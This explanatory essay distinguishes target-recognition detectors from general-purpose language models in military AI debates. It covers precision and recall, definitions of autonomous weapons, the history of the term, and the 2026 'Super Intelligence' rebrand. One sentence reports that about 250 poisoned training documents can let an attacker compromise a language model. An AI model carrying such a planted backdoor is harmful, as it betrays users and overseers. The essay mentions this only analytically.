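# How debates about military AI confuse target-recognition systems with general-purpose AI

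## What target-recognition systems and general-purpose models each do

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does work for armed forces that used to require human eyesight, judgement or language skills. It covers programs that pick out vehicles in drone video, steer missiles in their last seconds of flight or predict when aircraft parts will fail, as well as chatbots that draft staff papers. *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (Madhavan and Sahu, 2024) calls it a catch-all term, and most people who write about the subject would agree, though they still use it.

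Two kinds of system matter most in the policy debate. Perception-and-targeting AI finds, classifies or tracks objects in sensor data and helps aim or steer weapons at them. General-purpose models, of which large language models are the best known, take instructions in ordinary language and can attempt almost any task a person can describe. Both now usually rely on neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of multiplications and additions. Developers tune a network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match a set of examples. The two kinds of system otherwise differ in their inputs, outputs and failures, yet papers and speeches regularly use results about one as evidence about the other.

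### From sensor image to alarm

The main component of most perception-and-targeting AI is an object detector, a trained model that takes an image and returns boxes, class labels and confidence scores. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely used family of detectors. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from June 2026 in enough detail to trace how it processes an image.

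A visible-light or infrared camera captures a frame. Software scales the frame to a fixed size, commonly 640 by 640 pixels, and passes it to the network as a grid of numbers. The network's early layers of filters detect edges and textures, and later layers detect larger shapes such as a wheel or a turret. In one of YOLO26's two modes, the network then outputs four numbers that define a box and a score for every class it was trained on, for each of 8,400 positions in the image. Neighbouring positions often produce boxes for the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that overlap it. The other mode, which is the default, does not need this step because the developers trained it to give one box per object. It returns at most 300 detections per image, each a row of six numbers: four for the box, one for the class and one for the confidence.

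The software then discards every detection whose confidence falls below a threshold that someone has chosen, say 0.5. It shows the remaining detections to a person as boxes on a screen, or sends them to a guidance system, which converts the position of the box into steering commands. If the box drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left.

Nothing in this sequence is military. The small humanoid robot in *A Modular Object Detection System for Humanoid Robots Using YOLO* (2025) goes through the same steps to find basketballs and arrow markers, after training on no more than 150 images per class. A detector becomes a tank detector when people draw boxes around tanks in a few thousand pictures and developers train the network on them. It also stays within its list. A standard detector that knows "tank" and "truck" has no way to report that the tank's crew is climbing out with their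 hands up, because no output stands for that. (Some newer detectors accept a typed description in place of a fixed list.)

The models are small. YOLO26 comes in five sizes, from 2.4 million to 55.7 million parameters, and the smallest needs about 39 milliseconds per image on an ordinary server processor, without a graphics chip. The thermal-camera detector in *LTV-YOLO* (2026) takes up less than 10 megabytes and processes more than 50 frames a second on a compact onboard computer. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) includes detectors that run on microcontrollers, the cheap chips found in household appliances. A drone can therefore carry its detector and run it without a radio link. Ukrainian firms sell modules for this purpose, so that a drone can finish its attack after jamming has cut off the pilot.

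### Precision, recall and rare targets

Precision and recall describe how well a detector performs at a given threshold. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds.

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

recall = true alarms / (true alarms + missed targets)

Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall, because the detector produces fewer false alarms but misses more targets.

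Suppose a drone flies over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are tanks. Its detector has a recall of 90 per cent, so it finds 90 tanks and misses 10. Its false-positive rate, the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, is 1 per cent, so it raises 99 false alarms from the 9,900 other objects. The operator sees 189 alarms, of which 90 are tanks. Precision, the share of alarms that are tanks, is therefore 90/189, or about 48 per cent, even though most people would call the detector very good on hearing its recall and false-positive rate.

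The reason is that tanks are rare. If *p* is the share of tanks among all objects, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The same detector reaches a precision of 91 per cent when 1,000 of the 10,000 objects are tanks, but about 8 per cent when 10 are. A precision figure in a sales brochure is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how common the targets were in the test images.

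Setting the threshold is only partly a technical matter. *LTV-YOLO*, which describes a detector that looks for children near roads, uses 0.5 because that value gave the best balance of precision and recall on the test images while missing few children. Users are expected to adjust it to their own tolerance for risk. A false detection briefly delays the driver if a car brakes for a shadow, but it can kill a farmer if a missile mistakes a tractor for a tank.

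*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few public tests of detectors on actual military footage. Researchers from the Dutch research organisation TNO and several European defence firms and institutes ran eight types of freely available detector on 3,316 frames of people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks and BMP-1 fighting vehicles, filmed in France and in snowy Norway. The frames are not public, so no developer could have trained on them. The researchers measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true box by enough. With a required overlap of 50 per cent, the best detector scored 29.3 per cent. On small objects seen from the air, under a stricter overlap rule, none scored above 10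 per cent.

Those scores are poor, but they do not measure the performance of weapons in service. None of the models had trained on military images, because the study was testing how well civilian training would transfer. Some of the failures were also harmless. A detector loses marks if its box leaves out a tank's gun barrel, even though it has found the tank. But the test was lenient in one way, because it classed both tanks and family cars as "vehicle" and the models did not have to tell them apart. The study does establish that training images from the right setting still matter a great deal, and these are scarce for military targets. COCO, the civilian collection on which developers train most detectors, holds 328,000 images, while the drone dataset in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026), which includes a class for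 tanks, has 1,700.

### Autonomy without machine learning

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It needs a target profile, which describes what to attack, and a sensor to detect what matches that profile. It does not need AI, though many people assume it does. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) make this point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, and note that some classifications even include landmines.

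The Israeli Harpy finds its targets without a camera or a trained detector. It is a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area, waits for an enemy air-defence radar to transmit, and dives onto the source. Its manufacturer, IAI, advertises that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. IAI's brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous" and credits an "anti-radiation seeker", but doesn't mention machine learning. Engineers can specify in advance which radar frequencies and pulse patterns to look for. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey by engineers and philosophers, puts Harpy among the weapons that picked their own targets within preset limits before manufacturers began adding AI to weapons of this type. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the US Navy's last-ditch gun against incoming missiles, the Patriot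 air-defence system and smart anti-ship mines can also engage targets on their own, and none contains AI in the modern sense.

The US defence research agency DARPA divides AI into handcrafted systems, which follow if-then rules written by experts, and statistical systems, which derive their rules from data. Madhavan and Sahu explain that missile guidance and autopilots mostly fall into the first group. In everyday speech, people have stopped calling that group AI, so whether Harpy is an example of "military AI" depends on which decade's definition is used.

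Machine learning without autonomy is just as common. For example, a detector that marks vehicles in surveillance video for an analyst cannot fire anything. Some weapons have both. In an emergency, South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock onto a target without its operator, using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is less than ten hours of film, and they doubt that it is enough. The number of frames alone cannot settle whether they are right, since a network learns far more from 800,000 varied images than from ten hours of film of one tank on one road, but it is fair to ask the manufacturer whether the training data is sufficient. The question does not apply to Harpy, which does not use machine learning.

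A system's autonomy can also depend on its settings. With the same missiles and radar, the Patriot can run in a manual mode, in which a person gives the order to engage, or an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without that order.

### Decision support

In manual mode, the Patriot is close to a decision support system, which is software that gives people information, rankings or recommendations, including proposed targets, and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces have used such software since the 1970s, at first in the form of elaborate decision trees. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions: describing a situation, for instance by filtering reports; predicting developments, such as where enemy troops will move; and recommending a course of action or a target. Decision support systems can help at every stage of an operation, from drawing up target lists to assessing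 the damage afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon is used only during the attack itself.

A system's label doesn't show which techniques it uses. Lavender, an Israeli system known mainly from reporters' interviews with intelligence analysts, reportedly gave individual people a risk score calculated from phone records, social-media links and changes of address. It recommended human targets without needing an image or a bounding box. MetaConstellation, a product of the US software firm Palantir, combines image recognition, text analysis, alerts based on rules set by the user, and a window for typing questions in plain English. Calling "the AI" in such a product unreliable doesn't identify which part is unreliable.

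A false alarm in an autonomous weapon leads to an attack unless something stops it, while in a decision support system it causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. How much protection this offers depends on the person and on how much time and information they have, because people tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. Psychologists call this automation bias. Testing therefore has to cover the people using the software as well as the software itself.

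### From prompt to text, code and action

A large language model takes text as input. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Many current models also accept images, which the software cuts into small squares and converts in much the same way. The network processes the whole sequence and scores every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, as a candidate for the next token. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. Generating a page of text takes several hundred rounds.

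Training has two main stages. In the first, developers use an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public internet, to adjust the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Formally, they minimise the average of −log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. No one has to draw boxes or attach labels, because the correct next token is already in the text. In the second stage, developers reward useful behaviour, such as answers that people rate highly, programs that pass their tests and correct solutions to mathematical problems.

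The resulting model can answer questions, translate, write code, lay out plans and make tool calls. A tool call is still text, but in a format that other software recognises, such as the name of a search engine followed by a query. That software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Repeating this process many times produces an agent, a system that works through a long task by reading files, running programs and correcting its own mistakes.

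The YOLO26 detector returns at most 300 rows of six numbers, whereas a language model can return any text and, with tools attached, take any action the tools permit. Testers can calculate a language model's precision and recall for one narrow job, such as sorting intercepted messages, but no single pair of figures can describe the model as a whole. A language model also has no real equivalent of the detector's threshold, because the probability of a token measures how well the token continues the text, not how likely the finished sentence is to be true.

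Because of how they generate text, language models sometimes invent facts fluently, a well-known failure called hallucination. Wood and colleagues argue that everything a language model produces is a fabrication, some of which happens to be true, because the model only generates plausible next tokens. They are right about the mechanism, and right to dismiss one vendor's claim that a chatbot fed on approved documents cannot hallucinate. But the mechanism does not determine how often the answers are correct. Generating one token at a time, language models also write programs that run and proofs that a proof-checking program accepts, so their reliability has to be measured for each task.

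Wood and colleagues also describe two more specific weaknesses. A model that summarises regulations may replace a legal term with an everyday synonym, and so change what the rule requires. Planting as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can be enough for an attacker to compromise a model. The risk also depends on how the model is used. They judge that the Pentagon's GAMECHANGER avoids most of the problems because it uses a language model mainly to find the right passage among thousands of policy documents, and writes little text of its own.

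A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. A model stops being a frontier model once enough others surpass it, so regulators who need a fixed threshold have often used the amount of computation that went into training. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions differ over which tasks count, how closely AI must match people, and whether to include physical work. In 2024, Madhavan and Sahu still divided the field into AGI, which was hypothetical, and "narrow" AI, which covered everything that existed. Current models don't fit that division well. A model that can both draft a contract and repair a database is not narrow, whether or not it counts as AGI. General AI includes both frontier models and AGI, as opposed to systems that developers build for one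 task.

### The two kinds compared, and how findings cross over

The table compares a typical detector with a typical frontier model. Harpy fits in neither column, and a decision support system may use a detector, a frontier model, or both.

| | Perception-and-targeting AI | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Images or other sensor data in which people have marked the objects; military collections are small | Text, code and images, much of it from the public internet; then rated answers and tasks with checkable results |
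| Hardware in use | A microcontroller, a small onboard computer or one graphics chip, often on the weapon itself | For the largest models, many linked chips in a data centre, which users reach over a network |
| Tasks | Find, classify and track objects, usually from a fixed list; feed a guidance system | Answer questions, summarise, write code, plan, operate other software |
| Typical failures | Missed small or half-hidden objects; false alarms when targets are rare; lower accuracy in new terrain, weather or viewing angles | Invented facts, faulty reasoning, shifts of meaning, harmful or unwanted actions through tools |
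| What counts as a test | Precision and recall on labelled images from the place of use, then trials on the actual drone or missile | Question sets, tasks with automatic checks, long assignments in a closed environment, deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour |

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that language models and computer vision models both count as AI but "are not the same", and that much of the debate refers to both simply as "AI". Carry-over, which means applying a finding about one kind of AI system to another kind, happens in that part of the debate. It usually takes two steps after researchers find that system A has some property. Someone reports that "AI" has the property, and someone else, often in good faith, concludes that system B has it because B is also AI. Each step looks small, and the person who takes the second may never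 have seen the original study.

A typical detector gives the same output every time for the same input, while a chatbot usually does not, because it draws each token partly by chance. If YOLO26 processes the same image a hundred times on the same machine, it will return the same boxes each time, apart from rounding errors. Its confidence scores look like probabilities, but it computes them without random sampling. The Hoover Institution essay misses this difference when it says that traditional software always gives the same output for the same input and that AI, being probabilistic, does not. An officer who relied on the essay would expect a targeting system to give different answers for the same scene, when the likelier danger is that it makes the same mistake every time.

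Such an inference does hold when whatever causes the property in A is also present in B. For instance, detectors and language models both learn from examples, and both tend to do worse on material unlike anything in their training, so a general warning about this applies to both. The size of the drop may differ, though, even from one use of a detector to the next. When Liezenga and colleagues retrained one of their models on drone pictures of Chinese cities, its score on military footage from the air rose from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent, but its score on footage from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent.

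## How "military AI" came to mean vision and autonomy on weapons

Between about 2013 and 2018, "military AI" came to mean computer vision and autonomy on weapons in policy debates. For most of that time, this was a fair description of what armed forces were buying and what campaigners feared. The term was later applied to language models too, so people now apply the older associations, and some of the older evidence, to systems that work quite differently.

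### "Killer robots" and the open letter of 2015

The first campaigners worried more about autonomy than AI. In November 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on weapons able to choose and attack targets without human control. The US Defense Department issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons the same week. Both documents classed weapons by the role left to the operator. Human Rights Watch, for example, used three categories: weapons with a person "in the loop", who must give the command to fire; weapons with a person "on the loop", who can only override the machine; and weapons that need no person. By this test a weapon running on a few hand-written rules could be a killer robot, while a remotely piloted drone with excellent image recognition was not one as long as its pilot decided when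 to shoot.

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. That November, governments agreed to discuss the issue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The official name for the subject was "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which did not include the term "artificial intelligence". The treaty's member states held their first meeting on it in Geneva the following May.

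AI researchers brought the term into the debate. On 28 July 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Thousands of researchers eventually signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter defined autonomous weapons much as the campaigners had, as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. It gave the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who match preset criteria. It excluded cruise missiles, as well as remotely piloted drones whose operators make all the targeting decisions.

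The signatories argued that AI had advanced enough to make such weapons feasible within years. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare or expensive materials, so once one major power built them, others would mass-produce them and they would reach the black market. Terrorists and dictators would then have a cheap way to carry out assassinations and kill members of a chosen ethnic group. The signatories concluded that "starting a military AI arms race is a bad idea" and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

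Over about a page, the letter's wording moves from "autonomous weapons" to "AI weapons" and then to "a military AI arms race". This causes no confusion within the letter, because the definition is in the first paragraph and the signatories acknowledge that AI could also make battlefields safer. But people quoted the last phrase far more often than the definition. Out of context, "a military AI arms race" could include translation software and engine maintenance, which the proposed ban would not have covered.

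Hawking and Musk's signatures added to the confusion. Both had warned in 2014 that machines more intelligent than people might escape human control, and in January 2015 the same institute had published a separate open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial". A newspaper reader could easily confuse the warning about autonomous weapons with the warning about losing control of AI. The fear of losing control depends on machines that can outwit people, whereas the case against autonomous weapons depends only on cheap image recognition, cheap drones and a willing buyer, and would stand even if AI never became more intelligent than it was in 2015. Better target recognition on a quadcopter is therefore evidence of the danger from autonomous weapons, but tells us almost nothing about whether people will lose control of AI.

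### Drone video and Project Maven

By 2017 US drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. On 26 April of that year Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo creating the "Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team", better known as Project Maven. Its first job was to use computer vision to detect and classify objects in drone footage from the campaign against the Islamic State group, and alert analysts to them. People labelled images from the footage, contractors trained detectors to recognise 38 classes of object, and the first versions reached military units before the end of the year.

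Maven used machine learning but was not autonomous. The software sorted video by drawing boxes around vehicles and people, and analysts decided what they were looking at. Work's memo used the phrase "big data and machine learning", but that July the project's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, told a conference that the United States was in "an AI arms race". Officials were now applying the open letter's phrase to Maven.

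The public learned about Maven mainly through a dispute at Google. In March 2018 journalists reported that the company was helping the Pentagon with the project, and several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to stay out of "the business of war". Google replied that its software was for non-offensive uses and only flagged images for people to review. The employees feared that the same detections would help choose targets. Both descriptions could be true, because the software draws the same box around a truck whether an analyst files the image or passes it to a strike cell. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, a promise it withdrew in 2025.

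The Pentagon set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018. Its first director was Jack Shanahan, the general who had overseen Maven, so the department's first large organisation with "artificial intelligence" in its name began under someone whose main experience of the technology was object detection in drone video. In 2022 the center became part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

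### The strategists of 2018

Many scholars of war and strategy began writing about AI at about the same time. In 2018 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, compared it in the *Texas National Security Review* to electricity and the combustion engine, and asked which countries would gain most. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation studied how it might affect the risk of nuclear war. Their concerns included software that could find mobile missile launchers, which a country relies on to survive a first strike, and software that would advise leaders in a crisis. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* was mainly about autonomous weapons but included a chapter on machines with general intelligence.

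These writers knew the term was broad, but they had much narrower evidence to draw on, because the best-known successes of AI in those years were in image recognition and games. In 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for its nearest rival, and in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. The best-known failures were also in vision. In 2017 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a toy turtle with a specially designed pattern on its shell, and an image classifier labelled it a rifle from almost every angle.

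When an article from 2018 describes AI as brittle, it usually means that image classifiers fail on pictures unlike their training data, or on pictures that someone has altered to fool them. The warning remains sound for target recognition, but it is weaker evidence about a language model that writes code. Such a model may also be brittle, but researchers have to test language models to find out how. Because the article says "AI" throughout, someone who cites it eight years later may not notice that it is describing image classifiers.

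Claims about general-purpose AI were also applied to weapons. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Writers on drones and autonomous weapons quoted the remark repeatedly, though detecting trucks from the air would not let a country rule the world. The prediction makes sense, if at all, only for AI that could transform a whole economy and its science.

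### Language models under the old label

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In April 2023 Palantir, by then a major Maven contractor, showed a product in which an officer typed questions about an enemy unit into a chat window and received several proposed courses of action. In August 2023 the Pentagon formed Task Force Lima to study military uses of generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). In June and July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

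The Pentagon used the name "AI" for chatbots as well as target-recognition systems. Task Force Lima belonged to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also awarded the 2025 contracts. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which date from February 2020, already covered any chatbots it bought. Reusing the name made administrative sense, because the same officials had to arrange data, security reviews and procurement for both kinds of system. It also meant that a report on "the Pentagon's AI" could now be about a detector on a drone, a chatbot on an office computer, or a product that contained both.

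### Why one part stood for the whole

Weapons are easy to picture. In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones with facial recognition hunt down students and politicians, and millions of people watched it. A program that predicts when a fuel pump will fail is hard to make a film about, though it may save an air force more money than any drone. Newspapers illustrated articles about military AI with armed robots for the same reason.

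The Geneva talks had a similar effect on experts. Scholars who wanted to influence policy on military technology could write for a yearly meeting on autonomous weapons, attended by delegations and campaigners. No comparable forum existed for software that ranks intelligence reports or drafts orders, so for years much less was written about it. Diplomats had good reason to keep the talks narrow, since a treaty body for conventional weapons has no obvious mandate over such software. But outsiders often thought the talks were about military AI in general.

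Legal definitions, by contrast, were broad. The main US definition is in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, it dates from 1 January 2021, when the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Congress took the main wording almost unchanged from a definition that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had adopted in 2019. The US definition describes AI as a "machine-based system" that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

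An object detector easily fits the statute's definition of AI. Its developers set the objective of finding tanks, it predicts boxes and labels, and those predictions influence a real environment once a guidance system steers by them. A language model also fits, since it predicts tokens and recommends plans when asked. Harpy, the Israeli weapon that homes in on radar signals, is a harder case. It arguably makes decisions that influence a real environment, but the statute also describes AI systems as using automated analysis to turn what they perceive into models, then using those models to formulate options. A lawyer could dispute whether a seeker with preset radar frequencies does that.

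A broad definition of AI removes a reason to be specific. An official who writes "AI" in a policy paper is legally correct whichever system they mean, and readers assume it means the system they know best, which for most of the past decade has been an armed drone. These causes reinforced one another, though it would be hard to measure how much each contributed.

### What else the label covers

*Stop Saying "AI"*, the survey by Wood and colleagues, sorts military systems into four groups by the work they do. It shows how much a focus on armed drones leaves out.

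The first group is decision support. It includes software from the US company Primer that filters, translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech, face-matching software that Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine, and Israel's Gospel, which recommends buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure as targets. The second group is autonomous weapons. Some take over only in the last stretch of flight, some are aircraft that may one day plan whole missions, and some would fly in swarms. In one test, the German firm Helsing's Centaur software flew a Gripen fighter, with a human on board to supervise, in mock combat against a piloted Gripen. Centaur had been trained in simulated air battles by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Its main task was choosing manoeuvres, so it was neither an object detector nor a language model.

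The third group, called process optimisation, covers maintenance forecasts, automatic mid-air refuelling and wargames. DARPA's Gamebreaker program, launched in 2020, used AI systems to look for imbalances and exploitable rules in games such as *StarCraft II*, in the hope of finding strategies that human commanders overlook. The last group is office work, such as searching regulations, answering emails and writing reports.

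Wood and colleagues describe risks that differ considerably even within a group. Face-matching software may misidentify people, and may do so more often for some ethnic groups. Primer's software doesn't process faces, but it could misread a harmless local expression as suspicious. The worst failures tend to destroy an aircraft along with its data, so a maintenance program is trained mostly on data from aircraft that returned and may underestimate those failures. Refuelling software raises mainly technical questions, apart from keeping its flight plans clear of civilian aircraft.

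More surprisingly, they think that target recommendations may do more than autonomous weapons to let people hand over a grave moral decision, because an officer can approve a name on a list without really making a judgement. They see the problems with weapons of limited autonomy mostly as questions of reliability. This usefully corrects the idea that more autonomy always increases every risk. But it is hard to reconcile with their own summary table, which lists weakened responsibility and violations of human dignity as problems of autonomous targeting in general.

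They conclude that critiques of one type of system "will not always transfer" to other types. One critique that doesn't transfer would be enough to establish this. The summary table gives a better idea of how widely critiques apply. Of its 11 entries, 7 list biased data among the technical problems, while 3 list the weaknesses of language models and 2 list violations of dignity. An objection about biased training data therefore applies to most of the systems in the survey, while one about invented facts applies to few. Wood and colleagues cite four works that use "AI" vaguely and seven that avoid the problem, but they don't measure how common the vague usage is.

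The table also shows that the habit persists. It lists Harpy as an example of autonomous targeting and puts computer vision with neural networks first among that entry's core functions, although Harpy finds radar transmitters by their signals. Harpy also doesn't meet the survey's definition of AI, taken from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which requires a system to learn from data. The US statute has no such requirement, so a weapon could count as AI under the statute but not under the survey's definition.

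In the February 2026 preprint, Wood and colleagues wrote that "at no point" should people discuss, criticise or try to regulate "AI" as such. In the May journal version they softened this to "in general" and added that law and governance sometimes need an umbrella term to fix the scope of a rule. The concession is sensible, because a legislature that wanted to cover every machine-based system that makes predictions could hardly list them all, and a list would soon be out of date. It also narrows their complaint to cases where someone takes the umbrella term out of a statute and uses it to describe how a particular system behaves.

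### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the US government replaced the umbrella term "artificial intelligence". President Donald Trump announced the change to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported that the change followed protests over data centres and worries about jobs, and that Trump had asked his social media followers to vote on new names. "Superior intelligence" won at least one of the polls.

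The executive order followed on 29 September, under the title *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), executive departments and agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The order defines the new term by reference to section 9401(3), so it covers the same range of systems as the old one.

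AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. The order's capitalized term, "Super Intelligence", sounds the same in speech but includes anything that was AI under the 2021 statute. The smallest YOLO26 detector can only find trucks in a picture, but if it is fitted to an American military drone, it now counts as Super Intelligence in the Pentagon's official correspondence.

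The White House's reasons for the new name apply to only some of the systems it renamed. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the administration's argument that "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that the old name no longer does justice to their promise and rapid progress. This is a reasonable description of frontier models, which have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But the order carries the name over from these general-purpose models to every system in the statute, including detectors and maintenance software, which the argument was never meant to cover.

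A new legal definition may follow. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft one. Wiley expected the draft to build on Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council, which covered testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and promoting American technology. Those are mostly concerns about general-purpose models. If Congress wrote a definition around them and kept the present scope, object detectors would come under rules that legislators had designed for chatbots and hacking agents. The firm also warned that federal documents may stop matching the vocabulary of state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programs.

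The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office got a new logo and web address but kept the same programs, including the Maven Smart System, the command software that grew out of the 2017 drone-video project. In a press release reprinted by Soldier Systems (2026), Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" and would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure military superiority. According to the release, the office's mission is to enable an "SI-First" military.

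Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name does not mark a technical milestone. She found that the redesigned website named only two officials, and the Pentagon would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, and others told her that contractors, Congress and the troops who depend on the office's software need to know who is responsible for it. Vincent's headline calls the office a "frontier AI organization", which fits its contracts with the large AI companies but poorly describes software that marks vehicles in drone video.

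The armed services have not settled on one usage either. In October, the Naval Academy announced a school for computing, cybersecurity, "super intelligence, robotics and autonomous systems". This list separates robotics and autonomous systems from super intelligence, although they overlap heavily under the order's definition. That month the Army renamed its Futures and Concepts Command the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, keeping a distinct word for autonomy.

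Civilian departments also mix the terms. Giella found a State Department page that described an international supply-chain initiative as an effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence in science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded with his own executive order the day after Trump's. State agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence", whatever term the federal government adopts. This avoids a confusing change to the state's laws and contracts, but the term remains as broad as before.

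Representative Ted Lieu, also a California Democrat, objected on different grounds. In early December he predicted that, from the next year on, Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier large language model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it. That limit would at least tie the term to one kind of system. An object detector on a drone would still be called AI rather than SI, however accurate it was.

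## What rules on autonomous weapons cover and leave out

The main rules on autonomous weapons define them by function, as weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. A missile with a radio receiver and a list of frequencies can meet that definition, while even the most capable language model may not. Because the scope of these rules doesn't depend on any definition of AI, President Trump's new name for the technology barely affects them.

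### Two definitions by function

The older of the two main definitions is in Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* quotes the 2012 wording and calls it the most common definition. That wording covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 version changes "a human operator" to "an operator". Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a University of Exeter working paper, that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

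The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites "fire and forget" missiles, which fly by themselves to a target a person has identified. Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before troops receive them. The directive bans neither kind, and it does not apply to cyberspace systems, as the *Defense Primer* (2021) notes.

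The Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has started a debate about whether these definitions still work. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them rather than overhauling them. There is a good case for keeping their core, which still applies after a complete change of technology because it doesn't name any particular technology. Its weak point is the word "select", since people and software now often share the work of selecting targets.

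The UN talks on autonomous weapons took much longer to produce a definition. Governments set up a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and it first met in November 2017. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, published by the Danish research institute DIIS, reports that disagreements over how to define autonomy took up most of that meeting. In 2023 the treaty's members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" over the next three years, and the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

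Paragraph 25 of that report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that meets three further conditions. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Sari, quotes them. The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", do so "in a way that results in loss of life", and need no "intervention by a human being operating the system".

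Under one sub-paragraph, paragraph 25 does not cover a weapon if the people planning or carrying out an attack pick a specific target or a particular enemy formation. If they choose only a category, such as tanks, and leave the weapon to find one, the weapon is still covered. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained this before the report was adopted. He added, according to a United Nations transcript, that coverage depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt it.

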